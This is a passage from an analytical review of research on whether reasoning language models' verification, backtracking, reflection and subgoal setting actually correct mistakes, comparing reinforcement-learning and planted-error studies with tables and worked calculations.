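| Qwen-2.5-32B | Common | Little change | 45.9% → 61.9% | 16.0 |

The pattern from Countdown doesn't appear here. Mistral-Small-24B gained the most, and it developed verification and backtracking without priming. The two Qwen models started with more of both and gained less. Even Mistral-7B improved, though it never developed the behaviours and some of its responses became gibberish. Most of its improvement was on grade-school problems, where its accuracy rose from 21.2% to 75.0%. It barely improved on the hardest competition problems.

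The comparison is rough, because a ten-point gain is probably harder from 46% than from 5%, and the models differ in size and were given different prompts. Still, a base model can improve, and even acquire the behaviours, without showing them often at first.

The training setup also affects whether a model learns. Zeng and colleagues found that Mistral-7B did steadily worse as they gave it harder training problems, because its answers seldom earned a reward. Qwen-2.5-7B did worse when trained on easier problems. When they penalised answers in the wrong format, Llama-3.1-8B mainly adapted to the format and failed to learn. A model that learns little under one setup might therefore learn much more under another.

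### Mathematical knowledge as a rival explanation

Liu and colleagues worked with Llama-3.2-3B, the same base model that had struggled with Countdown, but trained it on maths problems. They compared three versions: the original, one with further pretraining on FineMath, a large collection of mathematical text, and one with additional training on maths questions and answers. These are the average scores on five benchmarks:

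| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With FineMath | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With FineMath, then questions and answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that knowledge of mathematics raises the ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve. They didn't select the text for verification or backtracking, and Gandhi and colleagues found both to be infrequent in FineMath. The behaviours could have increased anyway, but knowledge is the more natural explanation. (The version with the lowest score before reinforcement learning had the highest score after it, so once again the starting score was misleading.)

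The two explanations are compatible, because whether a model is limited by its search habits or its knowledge probably depends on the task. Countdown is mainly a search problem, so a model with poor search habits has the most to gain from better ones. Competition maths also requires knowledge of theorems and techniques, and backtracking will not help a model find a method it has never encountered.

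### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in nearly all the base models they examined, including the one behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning therefore amplified a behaviour that R1-Zero's base model already had.

Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) traced the behaviour back further. The study tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family whose developers have published versions saved at different points in pretraining. Each test gave the model a question and a chain of reasoning with a mistake in it, followed by the word "Wait,", and the model had to continue. The researchers had planted the mistake in some tests, and in others the model had made it in an earlier attempt.

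A 7-billion-parameter model showed signs of reflection after pretraining on only 38 billion tokens. It responded to one planted mistake with "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number", and suggested solving the problem step by step. As pretraining continued, the models found the right answer more often despite the planted mistakes. Across the six sets of problems, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training compute was 0.70 to 0.84. When the mistakes were the models' own, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.69, although the models acknowledged mistakes more and more often. These problems were harder by design, because they included only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong.

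*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* calls reflection a form of metacognition, but its tests can't establish that. Planted mistakes show whether a model can find an error in someone else's reasoning. The study also counts any correct answer after faulty reasoning as reflection, even if the model never mentions the fault. And because the reasoning was wrong in every test, a model that objected to everything would appear very reflective. The study would also have needed tests with correct reasoning, to see whether the models accepted it.

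The labels for explicit reflection are better supported than most. The researchers compared labels from the judge, DeepSeek-V3, with human labels on 120 questions from each of three datasets. People agreed with 95% to 100% of the judge's positive labels, but the judge identified only 61% to 76% of the cases of reflection that people found.

These results also help explain why some researchers had to teach backtracking first while others found it to be widespread. A model may be able to reflect when prompted with the word "Wait," but almost never do so unprompted. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it generates without such prompts, so how often the model reflects matters more than whether it can.

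Reflection that helps a model learn may not make its finished answers more accurate. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero to each maths question in a set and compared the responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Liu and colleagues point out that reflection might still have helped during training, by leading the model to explore more solutions.

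### How much backtracking should the examples contain?

More backtracking isn't always better. Cai and colleagues varied the number of backtracks in their priming examples for three kinds of puzzle. In Arc 1D, the model has to work out a rule that transforms a row of cells. The other two were Countdown and Sudoku. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning:

| Puzzle | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
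|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Countdown | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Sudoku | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |

On Countdown, all three models did best with examples that had one backtrack. With three backtracks, both Qwen models did worse than with none, while the Llama model still did somewhat better than with none. On Arc 1D, all three models did best with examples that had no backtracks.

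Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems call for more backtracking. This is plausible, but three puzzles are too few to establish it, and they differ in more than difficulty. Before any training, the smaller Qwen model solved 1.8% of the Arc 1D puzzles and 0.4% of the Countdown puzzles, so Arc 1D, the "easy" puzzle, was nearly as hard for that model as Countdown, the "moderate" one. Arc 1D may also have less to search through, because a small set of transformations covers it.

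The Sudoku results also varied a lot. The smaller Qwen model solved 28.9% of the puzzles after examples with five backtracks, but none after examples with one or ten. Llama did best with ten, but only 1.7 percentage points better than with five. Without priming, reinforcement learning failed on Sudoku. The reward stayed at 0.1, which is what a model received for putting its answer in the right format.

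Results from supervised fine-tuning are mixed too. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports higher accuracy after training on traces with more reflection, even with the same number of training tokens. But *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) finds that backtracking isn't always the best use of a model's compute after supervised fine-tuning. During further training with reinforcement learning on Countdown, models trained to backtrack developed in qualitatively different ways from models trained on direct solutions. The value of backtracking in training data can therefore depend on whether reinforcement learning follows.

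### Learning when to backtrack

Training examples that each contain a fixed number of backtracks can teach a model to backtrack, but they give little indication of when backtracking is worthwhile. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that models can learn to backtrack without learning when to do it. They studied small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a mixture of examples, some of which went straight to the answer while others backtracked and checked.

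The first word of the response largely determined which style the models used. When the researchers made a response begin with "Okay" or "Alright", the model usually backtracked, wrote much more and did better on maths benchmarks. When the response began with "To", the model tended to work through the problem without backtracking.

When the models chose their own first word, they often picked the less suitable style. They tended to answer directly when asked for sums in an unfamiliar number system, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, although starting with "Okay" improved their performance by up to 60%. They tended to reason at length on questions like "What is the capital of France?", and did worse than when they answered directly. A model that monitored its own thinking well should reason at length about the sums and answer the simple factual questions directly.

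These models had learned from examples and had not themselves gone through reinforcement learning afterwards. Sprague and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the stage that improves how and where a model uses such skills. To test this, researchers could repeat the first-word experiment before and after reinforcement learning and check whether the model learns to choose for itself the style each question needs.

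## Do checking and backtracking correct mistakes?

Researchers have studied this in two ways. Some look at the traces that models write on their own and count how often further work turns a wrong answer into a right one. Others put a mistake into a trace and see whether the model recovers. Checking and backtracking look almost useless when measured the first way, but the second method makes some recent models look very good at correcting themselves.

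### What happens after the first answer

The most detailed count of natural corrections is in *First Try Matters*, which covers eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 traces on problems from five maths benchmarks. An LLM judge then marked every candidate answer, meaning an answer to the whole problem that appears in the trace before the model gives its final answer. People checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94% of them. (This tells us that most of the marked answers were real, but not how many the judge missed.)

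The researchers defined a reflection as all the text between one candidate answer and the next, whether or not it looks like a check. Text before the first candidate was excluded. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens, but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates.

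Reflection was more useful as training material. The researchers truncated correct traces from stronger models after the first candidate answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned two small models on each version, using the same number of training tokens each time. Models trained on traces with six candidates were about 4 points more accurate than models trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection for only 0.3.

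Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. After it, two models' first answers were 7.7 and 4.6 points more accurate, while reflection contributed 0.1 and 0.3 points more. The researchers suggest that reflective traces expose a model to more ways of solving each problem. Training on traces in which reflection had fixed a wrong answer didn't make the models better at correcting their own mistakes.

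### Corrective share and repair rate

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, including those that follow a right answer, so models may fix much more than 2% of their mistakes. For example, a hypothetical model writes 1,000 reflections, 850 after a right answer and 150 after a wrong one, and repairs 20 of the wrong answers. Those 20 repairs are 2% of all its reflections, but the model has fixed about 13% of its mistakes.

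- The corrective share is the proportion of all reflections that repair an answer: 20 / 1,000 = 2%.
- The repair rate is the proportion of reflections after a wrong answer that repair it: 20 / 150 ≈ 13%.

A reflection can't correct an answer that is already right, so even a model that repaired every wrong answer would have a corrective share of only 15% here. The corrective share can also fall as a model improves. Suppose that after more training only 50 of the 1,000 reflections follow a wrong answer, and the model repairs 10 of them. Its repair rate has risen to 20%, but its corrective share has halved to 1%.

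To judge whether reflection works, we need both the repair rate and the rate at which reflection spoils right answers. If the model in the first example spoiled 1% of its 850 right answers, it would lose eight or nine of them but still repair more answers than it spoiled.

In the last training experiment in *First Try Matters*, when a small model gave a wrong candidate answer, its next candidate was right between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time. These rates are low, but the models solved only about 26% and 44% of the problems, so many of their wrong answers were probably to problems they couldn't have solved with any amount of checking. The rates are also per attempt, and one trace can contain several attempts.

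### What it costs to stop early

Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough estimate for a stronger model. The researchers trained a small detector to recognise candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B from thinking after the first one. This saved about 30% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The 3.8-point loss is about a fifth of the 19.1% of answers that were wrong with early stopping. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracies and is a net figure, since some reflections turn right answers into wrong ones.

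| Benchmark | Wrong when stopped at the first candidate | Wrong when left to finish | Errors removed by continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 54% |
| AMC | 10.0% | 7.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 22.1% | 17.9% | 19% |
| Olympiad Bench | 23.1% | 19.8% | 14% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 29.2% | 17% |

On MATH-500, the easiest of the five benchmarks, continuing to reason removed more than half of the errors. The true figures are probably somewhat lower. Reflection added at most 3.5 points for any of the eight models, so unless the difference is due to chance, the detector must sometimes have stopped Qwen3-8B before it had reached an answer.

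The researchers call it counterintuitive that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. The table shows that this is partly justified, because further work fixes a larger share of the errors on easy problems. But models make few errors on those problems, so most of the work still confirms right answers.

### Checks along the way

Counting reflection only from the first candidate answer misses any corrections the model made earlier. In the Countdown trace from the first section, the model rejects a result and changes course before it first reaches 32. Its first candidate answer is therefore correct, and this method counts no reflection in the trace. The omission matters most on hard problems, where models work longer before they propose an answer. Those earlier checks may be part of the reason a first answer is correct.

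Long and colleagues included intermediate results in their count and found similar proportions, with 85% to 95% of rechecks confirming earlier work. They conclude that models overuse self-verification and propose using past experience to suppress it.

However, the remaining 5% to 15% could matter a lot. At that rate, a trace with 20 rechecks would contain one to three corrections on average, and a single correction can make the final answer right. Useful checks on mostly correct work should also confirm it most of the time. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, and checking each step fixes half of the wrong ones without ever spoiling a right one. Then 97.5% of checks would change nothing, but checking would raise the chance that all 20 steps end up right from about 36% to about 60%.

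The waste comes from checking every result equally, and avoiding it requires some idea of which results are doubtful. *First Try Matters* tested using a second small model to predict, from the question alone, whether reflection would help. If it predicted a benefit, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. This reduced the average loss of accuracy from 3.8 points to 2.9, but it also reduced the saving in tokens from about 30% to 24.5%. On the AMC problems, accuracy was slightly worse than with no prediction. The question alone seems to be a weak guide to which answers need checking. A model with good self-monitoring would do better because it could also consider how its own attempt had gone.

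### Traces that change course

One might expect backtracking to correct the most answers when the model switches to a new strategy. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for such switches in small Qwen and Llama models during reinforcement learning. The models worked on maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free a car. They counted a trace as containing a switch only if it included a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o also judged that the approach had changed.

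About 6.3% of the traces met this standard. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.6% of the traces with a switch were correct, compared with 16.4% of those without one. Most of that gap comes from the mix of tasks. About 83% of the traces with a switch (calculated from the published figures) came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether or not it changed course.

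The results for maths are more informative. Traces with a switch were correct 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for those without. But models may switch more often on hard problems, which they would get wrong anyway. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 8. For crosswords, traces with a switch were correct more often (20% against 10%), but the difference that remained in the same-problem comparison could easily have been chance.

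Comparing attempts with and without a switch in approach can mislead even when they are attempts at the same problem, because a model may be more likely to switch when an attempt is going badly. Attempts with a switch could then fail more often even if switching helps. To measure the effect of switching, researchers need to estimate how the same attempt would have ended if the model had kept its approach. They could do this by stopping traces just before the switch and sampling many continuations, some with the switch and some without.

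The experiment may also have put traces with switches at a disadvantage, because the maths prompt set a limit of 750 tokens and a model that starts again needs more tokens than one that doesn't. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and again traces with a switch did worse (20% against 54%). But R1 solved only about half of the MATH-500 problems in this test, compared with 92% in a study by Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. If the short limit caused the difference, the test is weak evidence of how R1 backtracks when it has enough tokens to do so.

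The labels are another weak point. GPT-4o agreed well with the majority of human annotators (kappa 0.79), but this was measured on only 20 traces. Pairs of human annotators agreed less well with each other (average kappa 0.42).

### Asking the model to reconsider

As the first section mentioned, the smallest model did better on MATH-500 when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked it again with a line telling it to reconsider. They also tried this with two larger models, and the published counts are detailed enough to calculate how often each one repaired a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one:

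| Model | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 34% | 17% | +6.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 22% | 37% | −4.2 points |

The smallest model was no more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. Its accuracy still rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Llama spoiled right answers so often that reconsidering made it less accurate. Of the three, only Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one.

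Repetition alone wouldn't produce an 8-point gain, because if the model simply answered the same prompt twice, its second answers would on average be as accurate as its first. But the added line also included the instruction to think "step by step", which is known to improve accuracy on its own. The paper doesn't appear to include the obvious control, which is to ask again with that instruction but without suggesting that anything was wrong.

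d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro recommend asking a model to reconsider when it is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In a somewhat larger set of maths traces from the smallest model, the gain was 15.4 points for the most uncertain fifth of first attempts and 5.8 points for the rest.

Part of this difference could be regression to the mean. Some first attempts were uncertain because the model happened to start badly, and a fresh attempt would tend to go better even without a request to reconsider. When the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty had almost no relationship with success on the second attempt. But in a smaller follow-up with three differently worded lines, the same kind of analysis found a strong relationship. So it is unclear how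 well a model's uncertainty indicates when a second look will help.

### Planting a mistake

Researchers can plant a mistake in a trace so that they know where it is and what would have happened without it, which they don't know for mistakes in natural traces.

Silver and colleagues had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, for example by changing a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it were its own. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the inserted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated the pay at 1.5 times the rate, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected the result.

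These are the success rates for five of the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the last column, the opening came from a different model.

| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
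| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

R1 recovered almost completely, while the small models nearly always failed. QwQ, also a reasoning model, did well only when it continued its own text. Silver and colleagues noticed that it often didn't start its usual self-checking after an opening in a different style. Its ability to correct errors seems to depend on the style of the text as well as the error, which is odd if a sense that something is wrong triggers checking.

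In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same kind of problem. They altered partial solutions from the GSM8K dataset, so no model was continuing its own work. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when the solution contained a false equation such as 9 × 4 = 15, while larger models lost much less. Redundant steps did little harm to any model. Larger models had less of an advantage when the solution changed units partway through, such as from minutes to seconds, even though the mathematics remained valid.

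The most favourable results come from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They disrupted the traces of nine open reasoning models at five points and in seven ways, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. They sampled eight continuations and counted the model as robust if at least five were correct. Nearly all the models were robust on nearly all the problems. The main exception was the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The two strongest were still more than 99% accurate after as many as five wrong steps in one trace.

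These figures are high partly because von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had already solved, so that they could attribute any failure to the disruption. The models therefore never had to recover on a problem that was too hard for them.

### Does doubt help a model recover?

von Recum and colleagues used a language model to label expressions of doubt in the 20 sentences after each disruption. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after a disruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. So the models did tend to write their doubts where there was something to doubt, which is better evidence of monitoring than a high total would be.

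The models weren't very selective about which steps they doubted, though. When the researchers inserted a correct step written by another model, one reasoning model wrote "Wait", examined the step, and accepted it. The models may have been reacting partly to unfamiliar text. Doubt was also only slightly more common in traces that recovered than in those that didn't.

In one of two further tests of whether doubt causes recovery, another language model paraphrased the trace up to the point where the reasoning model took over. The paraphrase removed about half of the expressed doubt, and the reasoning model continued in the same confident style. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it kept the content correct. Von Recum and colleagues see this as evidence that doubt supports recovery. But paraphrasing changes much more than doubt, and QwQ's trouble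 with unfamiliar openings suggests that the change of style alone could lower accuracy.

The other test added the word "Wait" straight after the disruption. On logic problems, this raised the models' robustness by up to 20 points when the disruption was the start of an unrelated trace, but by less than 1 point when it was a wrong step. The models already recovered from most wrong steps without it, so there was little room for improvement, but the test gives little evidence that the word itself repairs reasoning errors.

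After a wrong step, most of the models also wrote 9% to 32% more tokens than in their original traces. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as many as before, but it did so even after a correct step, so extra length isn't a reliable sign that a model is correcting a mistake.

### Recovery without a written correction

A model can also reach the right answer without ever mentioning the mistake. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separated this from written correction. They altered one step in a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. These are their results for Gemma 2 9B on three sets of questions:

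| Questions | Right answer, mistake ignored | Right answer, mistake corrected in writing | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On the easy maths problems, the model almost always recovered without writing a correction, so a count of verification and backtracking would have missed nearly all of these recoveries.

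The split between the two kinds of recovery depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu tried four versions, and the share of recoveries labelled as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations found fewer written corrections than the judge had, so the figures in the middle column are probably too high.

The share of wrong answers is more reliable, and it rises with difficulty. On multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the subject "global facts". When Jia and Mu altered numbers in multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, compared with 3.9% for the same kind of alteration on GSM8K. People who checked a random sample put the error rate on BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% by the original method, but the order of the three sets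 stayed the same.

A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemma on the two harder sets. This comparison is hard to interpret because Jia and Mu altered the solution that the model writes after it finishes thinking, so its original thinking was presumably still available to it.

Jia and Mu's results for easy maths don't fit with those of Silver and colleagues, although both studies used GSM8K. Gemma 2 9B recovered from 96% of planted mistakes in Jia and Mu's study, while the larger Gemma 2 27B solved only 12% of the problems in the other. Jia and Mu changed one number or operation by a fixed rule, at various points in the solution. Silver and colleagues had a strong model choose the error and always placed it near the start, where Jia and Mu found mistakes to be more harmful than later on. Recovery rates evidently depend on the planted mistake as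 well as the model, but it isn't clear that these differences explain the whole gap.

### Natural and planted mistakes in the same models

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of mistake in the same four reasoning models. The researchers began each model's thinking with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and recorded whether the thinking ended with the right result and whether the final answer was right.

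On GSM8K, the three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 corrected the error during their thinking in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, their thinking ended with a wrong result but their final answer was right. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error during its thinking in 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on MATH-500.

The simplest explanation for silent recoveries is that the models ignored their thinking and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question in one version of the experiment and making the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. Some silent recoveries still occurred in both versions, and the researchers attribute these to an internal signal that something is wrong.

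Without planted errors, Phan and colleagues found such recoveries in only 1.9% of runs for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on GSM8K, and in less than 1% in every other case. Like the corrective share, these figures are percentages of all runs, including those where the thinking was right and there was nothing to recover from. The 8-billion-parameter model's thinking ended with a wrong result in 17.5% of runs, so it recovered in about 11% of those (1.9 / 17.5). For the other three models, the corrected figure on GSM8K is between 5% and 9%. These corrected rates are several times higher than the published ones but still far below the 55% to 78% for planted errors, so the denominator explains only part of the difference.

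### Why planted mistakes are easier to repair

Much of what remains could be due to which problems contain the mistakes. For example, a model might face 100 problems, 80 within its ability and 20 beyond it, and correct 90% of its mistakes on the first group and 5% on the second.

When the model works undisturbed, it makes mistakes on 10 of the 80 easier problems and corrects nine of them before giving a first answer. It gets all 20 hard problems wrong, which brings the total to 21 wrong first answers. If it then checks each one, it will correct about two, for a repair rate of 9%. Suppose instead that researchers plant a mistake in each of the 80 problems it can solve. The same model, with the same abilities, recovers on 72 of them, or 90%.

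Several of the results above are consistent with models correcting mistakes more reliably on easier problems. Continuing past the first answer removed a larger share of errors on MATH-500 than on the harder benchmarks. Jia and Mu found that planted mistakes did more damage on harder questions. Von Recum and colleagues found near-perfect recovery on problems that every model had solved.

Planted errors also differ from natural mistakes. A planted error usually contradicts the question or breaks a simple rule of arithmetic, so the model can find it by rereading or recalculating. Natural mistakes often come from a gap in the model's knowledge or a misreading of the question, and the model may repeat them when it checks. A student who believes that (a + b)² equals a² + b² will approve her wrong expansion every time she checks it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that errors written by another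 model may be artificially easy to correct.

They suggest a more realistic test that plants wrong steps the model itself is likely to generate. Researchers could go further and use mistakes the model has actually made on problems it solves about half the time. They would cut the trace just after the mistake, sample many continuations and count the repairs, whether written or silent. They would also need to cut other traces after a correct step, to see how often the model raises a false alarm. This would give a repair rate for natural mistakes on problems the model can solve, which neither kind of study has measured so far.

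## What does subgoal setting show about planning?

Subgoal setting is the hardest of the three behaviours to interpret. Researchers can judge verification and backtracking by whether they repair a mistake, but a subgoal has no mistake to repair. Subgoal setting is also the easiest to find, because almost any orderly solution has intermediate steps that a judge could label as subgoals, while verification requires a result to check and backtracking requires an approach to abandon.

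### When layout passes for planning

Zhang and colleagues give "Step 1... Step 2..." as their example of subgoal setting, though their judge's prompt had a somewhat better one, "First, I'll try to..., then I'll...". During training, they also told their models to "reason step by step", so many responses may have had numbered steps whether or not the model had planned anything. Their finding that planning was the most common behaviour in correct responses could therefore partly reflect formatting.

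The paper also includes a wrong solution that looks very well planned. The problem asks for the cosine of the angle at the tip of a cone, given that a sphere fits exactly inside the cone and the sphere's surface area equals the area of the cone's base. A Qwen3-8B model wrote seven numbered steps, from "Geometry Understanding" to "Verifying with Precise Calculations", and answered 0 instead of 7/25. In step 3, it used a wrong formula for the sphere's radius. In step 5, it concluded that the cone is as tall as the sphere, which is impossible because the sphere would have to reach the cone's tip. In step 7, it recalculated the angle from the same height and confirmed the wrong answer.

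GPT-4o then explained the error and gave the right answer, and the model tried again. It repeated the first six steps, including the wrong angle, before switching to a different formula. The failed and successful solutions had almost the same numbered steps.

### Three passages about one puzzle

The Countdown puzzle from the first section, in which the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, can separate three things that a judge might label as subgoal setting. These passages are invented:

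- Announcing steps: "First, I'll look at the numbers. Then I'll try some combinations. Finally, I'll check the result."
- Choosing a target: "30 + 2 = 32, so I need 2 from 25, 3 and 4."
- Revising the plan: "I can't get 2 from 25, 3 and 4. But 8 × 4 = 32, so I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3."

The announced steps would suit any Countdown puzzle, so they don't help with this one. Choosing 2 as a target narrows the search. There are 7,680 ways to write an expression with four different numbers, three operations and brackets, but only 192 with three numbers and two operations. (Many of these expressions are equivalent.) But no combination of 25, 3 and 4 makes 2, so the revised plan replaces that target with 8, which is 30 − 25 + 3.

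A judge that counts subgoals could find three in the passage that announces its steps and one in each of the others, so the passage with the least planning would get the highest count.

Announcing steps is no evidence that a model controls its own thinking. Choosing a target is evidence of planning, but it requires a judgment about numbers rather than about the model's own thinking, and the General Problem Solver set subgoals of this kind in the 1950s. Revising the plan is the best candidate for metacognition, because the model changes strategy after an attempt goes badly. But if it tried all 192 expressions before giving up, it could have been following a simple rule. If it stopped after a few attempts because none had come close, it judged its own progress, much like the mathematician in Schoenfeld's study who dropped unpromising ideas.

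### What happened to subgoal setting in training

If subgoals help a model solve problems, one might expect reinforcement learning to make them more common. The results vary:

| Study | Training and test | Measure | Subgoal setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Countdown, after priming with all four behaviours | Mean count | Fell |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Countdown, after priming with only backtracking and subgoal setting | Mean count | Persisted |
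| Liu and colleagues | Training for shorter reasoning, tested on AIME 2024 | Share of listed behaviours | Rose slightly |
| Pardinas and colleagues | Training on five kinds of task, tested on AIME 2025 | Share of steps | Rose from 0.5% to 1.4% |

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens useful behaviours and suppresses the others. On this view, a model that can check and retry has little need for subgoals in Countdown, where each attempt takes little computation. But subgoal setting persisted when the model had learned only subgoal setting and backtracking. Either its usefulness depends on what else the model can do, or training also preserves behaviours that do no harm. The length limit may also have mattered, because responses could be no longer than 1,024 tokens, and four behaviours leave less room for each than two do.

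The decline is also hard to attribute to subgoal setting in particular, because backward chaining declined with it. A sentence such as "I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3" can count towards both, so the loss of the same sentences could explain part of both declines. A fall in written subgoals also doesn't have to mean less planning. A model could keep aiming for 8 without writing it down, just as Qwen stopped writing out its checks during training.

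The slight rise in the share of subgoal setting in Liu and colleagues is no better evidence of more planning, because the large fall in backtracking by itself raises the other shares. Suppose a model's traces contain 100 behaviours, including 30 backtracks and 20 instances of subgoal setting. If training removes 22 of the backtracks and changes nothing else, subgoal setting rises from 20% to 26% of the total. The actual traces also shrank from about 16,000 tokens to about 5,300, so the number of subgoals per trace may well have fallen.

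The rise in subgoal setting that Pardinas and colleagues report is more likely to be real, because the number of steps per trace stayed about the same. In a trace of 200 steps, the rise would be from one subgoal to about three. Their rubric counts only announced targets, but the phrases it lists for the judge include "let's start by...", which can introduce an empty announcement as easily as a useful target. They describe the change without claiming that it caused the model's improvement.

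Gandhi and colleagues expect the effect of training to depend on the task, and these results are consistent with that. Dividing the work into parts probably helps more with competition problems than with Countdown. But the studies also differ in their models, judges and measures, so the contrast in results may have nothing to do with the tasks.

### Does planning text change the answer?

A more direct approach is to change a planning sentence and see what happens. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors*, using a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by function, and about 15.5% of the labels were "plan generation", meaning stating or deciding on a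 plan of action.

For each sentence, the researchers had the model write 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. From the first set, they used only continuations that began with a sentence of a different meaning, since a paraphrase of the original plan would reveal little about its effect. They then compared the final answers using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

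importance = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the model writes something else, and q(a) is the share when it writes the original sentence. Suppose 70% of continuations end in the answer 20 and 30% in 19 without the sentence, compared with 10% and 90% with it. The sentence's importance is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) ≈ 1.03.

By this measure, planning sentences had more influence than calculations or recalled facts, and so did sentences that express uncertainty, a category that includes backtracking. Calculations mattered most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. This is probably because a plan can't do much for the forced answer until the model has carried it out, while a calculation changes that answer even if an earlier plan had made the calculation almost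 inevitable.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the answer is 19. While the model pursued 20, its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily. It then jumped at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The forced-answer method didn't detect the importance of this sentence, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

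This looks like a good example of revising a plan. The model had just decided to recheck its answer of 20, and it switched methods about 30 sentences before it noted that the two methods disagreed. Perhaps its own processing indicated that 20 was doubtful. But when the model continued from just before sentence 13, it was much less likely to reach the right answer, so it didn't reliably make an equally good choice at that point. The switch in this trace may have been partly luck, since a model with good control would change course in most continuations.

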